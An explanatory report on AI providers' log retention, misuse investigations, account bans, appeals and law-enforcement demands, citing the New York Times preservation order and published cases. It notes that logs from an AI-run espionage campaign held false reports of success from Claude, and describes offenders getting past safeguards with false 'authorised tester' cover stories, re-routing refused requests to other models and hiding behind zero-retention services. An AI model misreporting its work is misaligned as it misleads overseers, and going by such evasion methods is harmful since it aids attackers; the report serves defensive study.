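The United States has no general law requiring online services to keep records of what their users do. The EU's AI Act sets minimum retention periods, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to record certain events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

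A general chatbot used to write an invoice is not a high-risk system, and the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models set no minimum period for storing conversations. The high-risk rules also do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

Police can, however, require a provider to keep existing records while they seek a legal order to see them. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2703(f), part of the Stored Communications Act, a US government body can send a *preservation request*, which obliges the provider to keep the records it already has for 90 days. A renewed request adds another 90. The statute does not require a judge to approve the request, and the provider hands nothing over until it receives a legal order.

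A preservation request can only save records that the provider still has. OpenAI (2026) warns police in its policy on government requests that "records may not be retained" without one. Suppose the offender used Gemini's programming interface and a US agency sends Google a request on day 50. Google must then keep content it would have deleted on day 55, and investigators have until day 140, or day 230 with a renewal, to get their legal order. If the request arrives on day 56, there may be nothing left to preserve. At OpenAI or Anthropic, the abuse logs for the same kind of interface would have been deleted two weeks before the firm noticed the fraud.

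The firm's local police have other ways to get records preserved. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland through an Irish company, which accepts preservation requests under Irish and EU law. Since 18 August 2026, authorities in most EU countries have also been able to send a European Preservation Order to a provider in another member state. The order requires the provider to preserve data for 60 days, and the authority can extend this by 30 days. The firm cannot issue either kind of demand, but it can ask the provider to keep the records voluntarily.

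All of this is easier when the police can identify an account, as they can in the spyware case. In the invoice case they can't, and a demand to preserve every conversation would cover millions of people with no connection to the fraud. In 2025, a US court in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats on roughly that scale.

### The New York Times order

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train language models. The newspaper and other plaintiffs wanted to know how often ChatGPT's outputs copied their work, and whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate the output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to erase and data that privacy laws required it to erase. She refused to reconsider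 a few days later because it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with most business use of OpenAI's API. Customers with ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or zero data retention were exempt, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Wang had confirmed the Enterprise exemption at a hearing on 27 May. OpenAI put the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

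OpenAI took its objections to District Judge Sidney Stein, who rejected them on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported.

On 9 October 2025, the court approved an agreement between the two sides that ended the order and allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion from 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. The data it kept dated from April to September 2025. It also had to keep preserving outputs from certain accounts the two sides had agreed on, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

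The dispute then moved from keeping chats to handing them over. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that OpenAI kept tens of billions of ChatGPT logs in the ordinary course of business. On 5 January 2026, Stein upheld orders to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million, with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs instead, but ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the judges rejected this. They thought users were sufficiently protected by the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing confidentiality order.

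In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the news organisations asked for sanctions. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that they accused OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search outputs for their content. The publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

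A court can therefore make a provider suspend deletion across most of a consumer service, even if the provider objects. It cannot recover data the provider never stored, so customers with zero data retention were unaffected. If an offender outside Europe had made the forged invoice in a temporary chat in July 2025, OpenAI would still have had the chat on day 45. OpenAI told users that it could use the preserved data only to meet legal obligations. A search warrant also creates a legal obligation, so police investigating an unrelated crime might have been able to get chats that OpenAI kept for a copyright case.

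### For and against keeping records longer

Anthropic's main argument for retention is that some misuse can't be seen in any single request. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, or spread an espionage campaign over many sessions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that stolen credentials are hard to detect unless the company can monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour. These arguments concern detection, for which a month may be enough. Fraud victims need records to be kept longer, because nobody looks for the output until the victim notices the loss.

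Suppose that half of all frauds come to light within 45 days, half of the rest within the next 45, and so on. In 37% of cases, a provider that deletes conversations after 30 days will still have the content when the victim notices. The figure rises to 75% with 90 days of storage, 94% with 180 days and more than 99% with a year. Extending storage from 30 to 90 days triples the amount of stored conversation and doubles the share of frauds that investigators might trace, while extending it from 180 days to a year doubles the amount stored but adds only about six percentage points to that share. This pattern of delays is invented, but if most victims notice within a few months, the case for keeping logs for 90 days is much stronger than the case for keeping them for years.

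Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a provider may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, a principle called *data minimisation*, and may not keep that data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, and it recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, so a provider can make a reasonable case for keeping abuse logs for a month or two. Storing everybody's conversations for years in case the police ask for some of them would be much harder to justify.

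Governments would also have trouble requiring this by law. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of people's calls and connections for six months to two years, even though the records left out what people said. The judges objected, among other things, that the directive covered everyone, including people with no link to serious crime.

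Longer storage also makes a security breach worse. A thief who copied a year of logs would get about twelve times as many conversations as one who copied a month. Nearly all would belong to people nobody suspects of a crime, and some would contain medical details or confidential business plans.

Users and customers have reacted badly to retention they did not expect. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* quotes a post by a user who had just learned that OpenAI was keeping deleted chats "to be investigated by a judge". The post drew more than a million views. The software engineer Simon Willison predicted that paying customers might switch to providers not covered by the court order.

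Businesses objected to Anthropic's 30-day rule too. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the new models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them because storing their data would violate the GDPR and other privacy rules. This overstates what the GDPR prohibits, though many of these firms have stricter duties of confidentiality. Anthropic announced a way around the requirement within three months. Offenders can also avoid such rules by switching to other models, including ones they run themselves.

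### Keeping less than the whole conversation

A provider could delete conversations after 30 days, leaving no old ones for a thief to read, but keep a hash of every output, together with the account number and the time. Police could then submit a forged invoice and find out whether any account had produced that exact file. But any later edit to the invoice would prevent a match.

Separately hashing short, overlapping runs of words, called shingles, would work better on edited text. Google Cloud creates "anonymized shingles" from its frontier-model logs to look for patterns of misuse. *Embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, tolerate still more editing, but an embedding of one invoice would resemble those of thousands of others. Embeddings can also expose the original text. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University reconstructed most 32-token passages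 word for word from their embeddings.

The GDPR still applies under either method if the provider can connect the data to an account. Both methods also raise the same privacy problem as a watermark with a user number, because someone with access could check whether a particular user had generated a particular sentence.

Another option is to keep data longer only for flagged accounts. Anthropic already does something similar with flagged conversations. This spares most users the longer retention, and it works better for hacking than for fraud. But a mistaken flag could keep a novelist's scene about a swindler in the provider's files for two years. A provider could also treat a victim's report as a flag, search for the output immediately and preserve any match, but this would work only if the logs still existed when the victim complained.

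OpenAI and Anthropic are trying a third approach with business customers. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the companies' positions, but by early September Anthropic had announced a system similar to OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes its version, Private Safety Processing, which puts prompts and outputs in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its own machines, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems examine related requests together. If they detect misuse, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity.

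Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the product's alerts contain no prompts or responses and that Anthropic's staff cannot review the stored conversations. Customers can feed the alerts into their existing security software and do their own investigations.

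Police then have to ask the customer for the records. A bank whose access key was misused by a thief has the records and a strong reason to help, but if the customer is the offender, they can delete the evidence from their own storage.

An independent escrow would deal with that weakness. The provider would encrypt the logs and split the key with an outside body, and the two would combine their parts only under a court order. The offender could not destroy the evidence, and a thief who broke into the provider would get only encrypted files. But in the invoice case investigators have no account to name, so they would need either a searchable set of hashes or an order to decrypt everybody's logs. Users would also have to trust courts to grant such orders sparingly, and those who followed the New York Times case may doubt that courts would.

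## Investigating the account

A log match or an access key gives the provider an account number. Its investigators then have to find out how people used the account, whether they ran others, and who they were. No judge has to approve this work. The main limits on it are privacy law and the provider's own contracts and policies.

### From a tip to preserved records

An investigation begins with an internal flag or an outside tip, which someone has to check before acting on it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles internal flags, mainly for threats of violence. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or ask for a more detailed review. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk against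 set criteria.

Investigators check an outside tip against the provider's own records. OpenAI once told Anthropic that banned users were returning to its platform. Anthropic looked for related activity on its own service and found an account producing political posts for Kenya in batches of exactly 50, written to look like spontaneous comments from the public. Public reporting can also serve as a tip. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the company used it to find many accounts belonging to North Koreans who held remote technology jobs under false identities. Intelligence from partners then led the company to more.

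In the spyware case, looking up the key takes very little time, but investigators should still ask for the spyware itself and not just a typed copy of the key. With the file, they can confirm where the key came from and see what the program did with it.

The next step is to preserve the records. For its newest models, Anthropic exempts prompts and outputs from automatic deletion if they are part of a safety investigation. Some business customers encrypt their stored data with a key they control. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* explains that the company can re-encrypt the relevant content so that it no longer depends on that key, which prevents the customer from ending an investigation by withdrawing the key. An employee must review the content before Anthropic preserves it this way, so the content may be lost if a tip about it goes unread for a month.

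Investigators also need to preserve the records before they ban a user. Anthropic lets banned users log back in to delete their accounts, which an offender has reason to do.

### Who may read the conversations

Software screens far more conversations than people do. By default, Anthropic employees cannot open a conversation on the company's consumer plans unless the user has shared it as feedback or the company needs to enforce its usage policy. In an enforcement case, according to Anthropic, only designated members of the trust and safety team may read the conversation, and only as far as their evaluation requires. OpenAI's reviewers also work under access limits and confidentiality rules.

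When an Anthropic employee views a message from a business customer enrolled in Access Transparency, the customer receives a record within two business days. The record includes the time, the message's identification number, the employee's team but not their name, and the reason, either a safety review or an incident affecting the customer. Anthropic offers this only to eligible business customers, not to consumer accounts.

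These notices protect honest companies from unjustified snooping, but they could warn an offender. A fraudster with an enrolled account would learn that someone had read a particular message, possibly before the investigators had finished. Checking eligibility reduces that risk, but not if the offender works for an eligible company.

If the customer has zero data retention, OpenAI's staff usually have nothing to review, so investigators have to rely on billing records, connection data and whatever the customer is willing to share.

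### Two espionage investigations

The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 produced more activity than people could have reviewed unaided. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at times performing several operations a second. Anthropic says its investigators used Claude to analyse the data. They still had to check the results, because the logs contained false reports of success from Claude.

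The notes Claude kept for the attackers were probably useful too. They listed the systems it found, the passwords it took and the data it copied, so that one operator could take over from another. Notes like these give investigators a list of possible victims to verify. The logs also showed where people had made decisions. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, then a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the attack. That approval is much better evidence of a person's intent than anything Claude did by itself.

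During its ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them instead of waiting until it had mapped the whole campaign. The bans may not have removed the intruders from the victims' networks. There was evidence that the group had passed its access on to other teams.

The September 2026 report describes a Russian-linked espionage operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. The company judged that its findings fit public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. One operator was a Russian speaker who used the name "JackPoterz". Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and drone manufacturers. The group did not necessarily break into all of them, because the number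 includes organisations that appeared in its plans and scans as well as those it attacked.

The group took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa. In another campaign, it copied mail from at least eight organisations. It also compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests' connections to its own servers, where it could try to infect their phones and laptops. Microsoft had described the hotel method in July 2026. Its view is valuable because an AI provider mostly sees an attack being prepared and directed, while a security company can see what happened on the victims' machines.

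The group used AI to check whether antivirus products recognised its malware. If one did, AI agents rewrote the program until it went undetected. Losing access to Claude would disrupt that cycle, but it would not cancel stolen login tokens or remove the devices the group had registered on victims' systems. The victims have to do that themselves, so they need to know about the intrusion.

### Finding the other accounts

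Offenders often use many accounts, so investigators look for common features such as shared payment details, shared internet addresses, and reused files or instructions. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce false political news. Each time, his program requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. A pattern this specific is strong evidence that the accounts are linked.

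A shared internet address can be much weaker evidence. Anthropic found the same commercial VPN exit in two of three Chinese surveillance cases, but a VPN sends many customers' traffic through the same machines, so two of its users may have no connection to each other. A network of fraudulent accounts that served Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Investigators who assumed the network served only Alibaba would have blamed it for its competitors' requests.

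Even a correct link between accounts doesn't show that every account was used in the crime. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a small Russian team that was building software for a swarm of attack drones, but eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. The company says that in its weapons cases it banned every account it could link to the people involved, which stops a team from switching to another account. That policy is reasonable when the same few people control all the accounts, but it could punish a colleague who only shared an office connection. A provider can record why it linked an account separately from what the account was used for, so that a later reviewer can tell the two apart.

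### Judging intent and harm

A user's stated purpose is weak evidence of intent. In 2025 a criminal used Claude in data thefts that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. His standing instructions said he was an authorised security tester, much like the spies' cover story later that year. But he also had Claude do work that no security test requires, studying the victims' finances to set the ransom and writing demands that ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

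Fraud may be less obvious in any one conversation. The Chinese dating-app studio's AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and users saw roughly three of these personas for every real person. The studio paid the real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, so that anyone who became suspicious would find a real person. Developer documentation provided clearer evidence of intent. Anthropic found that the apps had a feature that switched on only while Apple or Google was reviewing them, and that the studio could hide its outside payment system during a review.

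The investigators could count personas, messages and users, but not every message is a separate injury. Financial losses are harder to establish from an AI provider's records, because the money moved through payment companies. For a criminal case, police would want to know who paid, how much, and whether they would have paid if they had known they were talking to software.

The largest published comparison of offenders' accounts is Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, chosen from a larger number of bans because the company had enough detail to assess the users' techniques thoroughly. Anthropic classified those techniques using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers operate, and gave the users risk scores.

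Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network after breaking in. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

That increase may show that attackers became more dangerous, but the way the accounts were selected makes it hard to be sure. Accounts that did more would tend to leave more detail, and Anthropic's detection may have changed during the year. The sample also leaves out everyone the company failed to catch. It covers cyberattacks, so it is of little help in assessing someone who only writes false invoices.

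Still, the study shows investigators that counting techniques does little to separate the least-skilled users, who employed about 16 on average, from the most skilled, who employed about 20. The 2025 espionage campaign used 30, comparable to many medium-risk users, yet it received the maximum risk score of 100. Anthropic found that a better sign was how much tooling attackers had built around the model to carry out a chain of steps without them.

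### An account is not a culprit

The September 2026 report shows how easily investigators could blame the wrong company. According to Anthropic, suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used a victim company's access key for about three weeks after taking it from one of the company's software suppliers. During that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform, continued an attack on a nonprofit and worked on a website that sold stolen card details.

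An investigator who assumed that one person had written all the requests might conclude that the company employed a hacker. Connection times and locations, or a sudden change of language or subject, could suggest that more than one person was involved. But some thieves deliberately blend in. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys, which he found by scanning publicly available software packages. His program switched between keys and mixed his requests with the owners' normal traffic. He broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations he targeted.

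Resold accounts cause a different problem, because investigators have to separate the customers' conversations before they can say anything about a particular user. The relay account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of those customers drafted an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The person who opened the account may have known nothing about the application, and the other customers had no part in it.

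People also lose control of their logins. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and stole their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. The customers may have broken Anthropic's rules by seeking an unauthorised discount, but that does not make them responsible for what the next buyer did with their accounts.

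Ordinary account sharing can also mislead investigators. If four employees use one login, the name on the account narrows the search only to their office. Police may need work schedules, door records or the contents of a laptop to identify who typed a request.

### The key in the spyware

Suppose the key in the spyware case belongs to a small software company that has been a customer for two years. Most requests come from the company's own servers during working hours. Since March, somebody has also been using the key at night, from rented machines in another country, to leave short encrypted messages. The key looks stolen, although an employee could be responsible.

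The provider can compare its list of requests with the company's logs. Requests missing from the company's logs came from a thief or from an employee who bypassed the company's software. Anthropic's API makes this easier because it returns an ID with every answer, which customers can save with the name of the user who made the request.

The provider may alert the culprit if it writes to the employee who created the key, so it is safer to contact a security officer whose details it has confirmed independently. If theft remains the likely explanation, the provider can revoke that key and help the company replace it without closing the whole account.

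If somebody opened the account last month under a false name, and only the spyware has ever used it, closing it won't harm an innocent business. The provider can close it as soon as it has copied the records, unless it has a good reason to keep monitoring it.

### Ban, block or watch

An immediate ban stops the provider's own system from contributing to further harm, but it also alerts the suspect. In the dating-app case, each extra day of observation would have let personas posing as real people send roughly 170,000 more messages. The provider would have needed a strong reason to allow that, especially since it already had a large sample of the conversations.

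A ban achieves less the sooner the offender comes back. Suppose a fraudster finds five new victims a day. If a ban would end the fraud for good, watching him for four more days means 20 more people lose money. If he will return three days after any ban, a ban spares 15 people whether it comes today or in four days. Watching then does much less harm than it seems to, and it may reveal the accounts he would use to return. But the provider rarely knows beforehand whether a fraudster will come back, and the people defrauded during those four days could fairly complain.

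Offenders come back quickly, so a ban doesn't have to end the gathering of evidence, provided investigators can recognise the same people when they return. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists hidden access to Claude, partly for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The operator regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic learned from this later activity that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal, and that the operator was building a way to send sensitive requests to more permissive models.

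There are options between banning and watching:

| Action | What it protects | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block particular requests | Stops the most dangerous help while the account stays open | The user may rephrase the request or take it to another model |
| Revoke one access key | Cuts off a thief while the owner keeps the account | The thief notices and may have other keys |
| Require proof of identity | May let a legitimate user stay | A prepared offender may have false documents |
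| Watch quietly for a set time | May reveal accomplices, victims and new accounts | Harm continues with the provider's knowledge |

Blocking failed to contain the virology platform because its developers sent refused requests to a competitor's model. Blocking worked better against a researcher who was planning to adapt bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's safeguards restricted that work to its weakest models, which limited the help he could get over several weeks.

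In the spyware case, most of the evidence may already be in the account. The provider can quickly copy stored messages and connection records, then revoke the key. Longer observation is more useful if the spyware deletes each command after reading it, as SesameOp did, because investigators can then capture only new commands. Even so, letting spies go on copying an organisation's files is hard to justify unless the victim knows and has had a chance to protect itself. Anyone who decides to watch should set an end date and agree in advance what would trigger an immediate ban, such as a new victim or a threat to someone's safety.

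### Findings a court can use

A provider's investigators want to stop misuse, and they can act on probabilities. A prosecutor may need the same records a year later to prove who committed a crime. Preparing for that at the start is much easier than reconstructing events later.

The investigator should copy the original logs unedited and calculate a hash of the copy, so that anyone can detect later changes. A written record, which courts call a *chain of custody*, should show who made the copy, when and how, and everyone who handled it afterwards. Anthropic's tamper-proof log of reviewers' access could help show that every access to the conversations was recorded, but not that the conversations were complete.

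Notes should separate what the logs record, such as "This account requested a payment letter at 14:02", from what somebody concluded, such as "The user intended to defraud the firm". Whoever wrote the conclusion may have to defend it in court. If an AI model summarised the logs, an investigator should check each important statement against the original, because the defence will ask about this.

Records that point away from the suspect need the same care. In the invoice case, they might show that someone else was logged in when the recording was made with the account. US courts generally let prosecutors use defendants' own words against them, but prosecutors must first show that the defendant wrote those words. They may be unable to show this for a prompt from a shared or stolen account.

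A provider must also be careful about working too closely with police. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984) that it does not apply to searches a private company makes on its own. If officers tell a provider which conversations to read, or ask it to leave an account open so they can learn more, a judge may treat the company as their agent and exclude the evidence. The provider should therefore record its own reasons for opening an investigation and for continuing to monitor the account. Police who want more than the provider's own investigation produces can seek a legal order.

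### Appeals by banned users

Investigations like the ones above are a tiny part of enforcement. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, so human investigators cannot have studied most of them closely (Anthropic, 2026). It also bans people for reasons unrelated to crime, such as opening an account in a country it does not serve.

The figures for the previous half-year come from an earlier edition of the same page by Anthropic (2026).

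| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

In both periods, about 3.5% of banned users appealed, but the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, become more willing to reverse them, or banned a different mix of people. The figures do not give the overall rate of wrongful bans. Someone who runs thousands of fake accounts is unlikely to appeal for each one, while an innocent person may give up or open an account elsewhere. Some appeals filed late in one period may also get an answer in the next.

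A banned user can appeal by logging in and filling out a form, which Anthropic's safeguards team reviews. The company warns that replies are currently slower than usual. If Anthropic has put a whole organisation on hold, a member whose own account is in good standing can request a review. Banned users can also export their data, but Anthropic may restrict what they get, depending on the violation.

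Besides an appeal form, a person whose key was stolen needs to know when the requests arrived and where they came from, so they can show that somebody else made them. The provider has good reason not to explain exactly how it detected the requests, since an offender could use the explanation to avoid detection next time, but it could still share the times, approximate locations and type of violation. Someone other than the investigator who recommended the ban should review the appeal, because the investigator has already accepted one explanation of the evidence.

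### When a business customer knows the user

If the offender used an app built on the provider's model, the provider's records may identify only the app's builder. The provider can send the builder the IDs of the suspicious requests and ask it to find the user in its own logs. The builder can then preserve the user's records and close their account, and the provider does not need to learn the user's name.

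This works only if the builder saved the numbers. Anthropic advises customers enrolled in Access Transparency to save them, but it does not offer the programme to platforms that serve their own users, the businesses most likely to need such a match. A provider could make saving the numbers a condition of using its interface. That would link each request to a user, but the link would stay with the builder, which already knows its users.

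Providers can also put pressure on the builder. Anthropic warns API customers based on violations across their whole account, so one abusive user may lead to a warning for a builder with thousands of honest users. This gives the builder a reason to act. Cutting off the builder would stop the abuse but also take the service away from everyone else, so it makes more sense when the builder ignores warnings or is part of the crime.

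Willing reports that under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer also decides who reviews flagged activity. A bank with its own fraud investigators may review it better than an AI company could, but a small app builder may have nobody to do it.

The virology platform exploited such privacy by sending its users' requests through a service with zero data retention, which hid the requests' content. Investigators learned more because the developers had used other Claude accounts, outside that service, to build and maintain the platform. After the bans, its users kept reaching Claude through businesses with zero-retention contracts.

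A provider can ask such a business to investigate and can stop serving it if it refuses, but the provider cannot search the business's premises for the records or force it to name a user. If the business will not cooperate, the police need a legal order addressed to the company that holds the records identifying the user.

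## Police and court demands for user data

In the United States, the legal order police need depends on the records they want. The Stored Communications Act sets three levels of order, and investigators have to show more to get each higher one.

A subpoena is the easiest to get, since prosecutors can usually issue one without asking a judge. They can use it to get an account's basic records, including the user's name, the times and IP addresses of connections, and the card that paid for the subscription. They need a court order under section 2703(d) of the Act for other non-content data, such as a daily log of the features an account used. A judge can grant one if specific facts give reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation. Police need a warrant for content, which requires probable cause, meaning a "fair probability" that the search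 will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must describe what the police may search and what they may take.

The text of the Act still lets investigators get some content without a warrant, including messages more than 180 days old. But in 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of email, and large providers have generally insisted on one since. Microsoft, which also hosts other developers' models, requires a subpoena for non-content data and a warrant for content.

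### Are prompts and outputs "contents"?

Congress wrote the Stored Communications Act in 1986 for email and rented computer storage. If it doesn't cover AI providers, neither its warrant requirement nor its limits on voluntary disclosure apply to them. A provider could then give a user's chats to the police, or to a defrauded bank, unless its own promises or another privacy law prohibited it.

The Act covers services that let users send and receive communications, and services that store or process data for the public. It defines contents as information concerning the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that both prompts and outputs fit this definition.

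Pfefferkorn argues that a prompt can be a communication even though a chatbot is not a person. She says that for more than 20 years courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications, although only a machine is at the other end. Courts have also counted search queries and information typed into web forms as contents. She cites two surveillance-law specialists, Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who conclude from the Act's legislative history that a prompt qualifies "even if there is no second party or communicant".

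Federal investigators seem to agree. When they sought a warrant for ChatGPT data in Maine in 2025, they cited the Act's sections on content. Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have reused a template written for email. The FBI also obtained a warrant for a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot, even though xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

The argument about "contents" is strong, but the Act's other definitions could still leave some chats unprotected. Its rules for storage and processing services cover content only if the provider holds it solely for those purposes and has no authority to use it for others. A company that trains its models on users' chats has such authority, so a prosecutor could argue that the rules don't cover those chats. The rules for communication services cover "electronic storage", which the Act defines as backup copies and temporary storage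 during transmission. A year-old chat that the user still opens from a menu may not qualify as either.

The Fourth Amendment could require a warrant whatever the Act says. But in May 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* found no federal ruling on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. In June, the Supreme Court decided a case about phone locations that makes such a ruling more likely.

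### What the companies require, and when they tell the user

OpenAI asks officials to state who is making the demand, which records they want and what period the records cover. The demand must also contain enough information to "unambiguously identify" the account. OpenAI closely follows the levels of legal process in American law, requiring a warrant or its equivalent for content. It provides only the data the order specifies.

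Anthropic challenges or rejects demands it considers vague or too broad. It wants agencies to approach the customer first where possible. This is sensible if the customer is a bank whose employee misused its account, or an app builder that knows its own users. But if the customer is the suspected fraudster, the request gives them a chance to delete the evidence.

Both companies normally notify the user, but make an exception for emergencies. OpenAI does so before disclosing the data, which gives the user time to challenge the demand in court. A US judge can forbid notice if it would endanger someone, cause a suspect to flee, or lead to the destruction of evidence. OpenAI tells the user when such an order expires.

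OpenAI may also withhold notice when it would be counterproductive, and gives a compromised account as an example. In the spyware case, a message to the account might reach the spies instead of the company whose key they stole.

If a court forbids a provider from telling a user about a demand for their data, only the provider can object before the police receive it. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would challenge a questionable warrant on behalf of a user who doesn't know about it, and whether it has ever tried to have a gag order lifted. In its policy, OpenAI does not commit to doing either.

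### Secret national security orders

Investigators in an espionage case may never use an ordinary warrant. The FBI can use a *national security letter* to demand a customer's identity and billing records without a judge's approval, and it usually bars the provider from telling anyone. To obtain content, the government can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), under which a special court meets in secret.

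Section 702 of FISA allowed the government to require providers to help monitor foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Congress let it lapse on 13 June 2026, according to Tech Policy Press (2026), but directives already issued under it can remain in force.

Companies may publish the number of these secret demands only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. It also received 309 ordinary government requests in that period, so secret demands could have increased its total by anywhere from zero to about 80%. Anthropic publishes its range after a one-year delay and reported 0 to 99 for 2024.

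### How many demands arrive

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the most recent figures, for the first half of 2026. The table also shows how often companies disclosed data, if they have published this.

| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January–June 2024 | 29 (data disclosed in 18, or 62%) | 8 (6, or 75%) | 0 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43, or 75%) | 13 (10, or 77%) | 1 (1) |
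| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146, or 65%) | 75 (62, or 83%) | 10 (1, or 10%) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7, or 35%) | 2 (2, or 100%) | 0 |

OpenAI's total rose from 37 requests to 794 in two years. That is still very few for a service that already had about 800 million weekly users in autumn 2025. But a single request can cover several people. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed non-content data about 307 accounts in response to 146 requests.

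The companies don't say why they turned requests down. A demand may have been invalid, the police may have withdrawn it, or the records may no longer have existed. OpenAI disclosed content more often than non-content data, perhaps because a judge has usually checked a warrant before the company receives it.

According to its latest report as of July 2026, Anthropic received 22 requests for disclosure and issued 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025. Even allowing for bans unrelated to crime, the difference suggests that police rarely follow up on the misuse a provider finds.

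### Chats seized from the suspect, and legal privilege

These counts leave out chats that police find on a suspect's own devices. In a vandalism case that the Congressional Research Service describes, the suspect gave police his phone's passcode and agreed to a search. They found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields.

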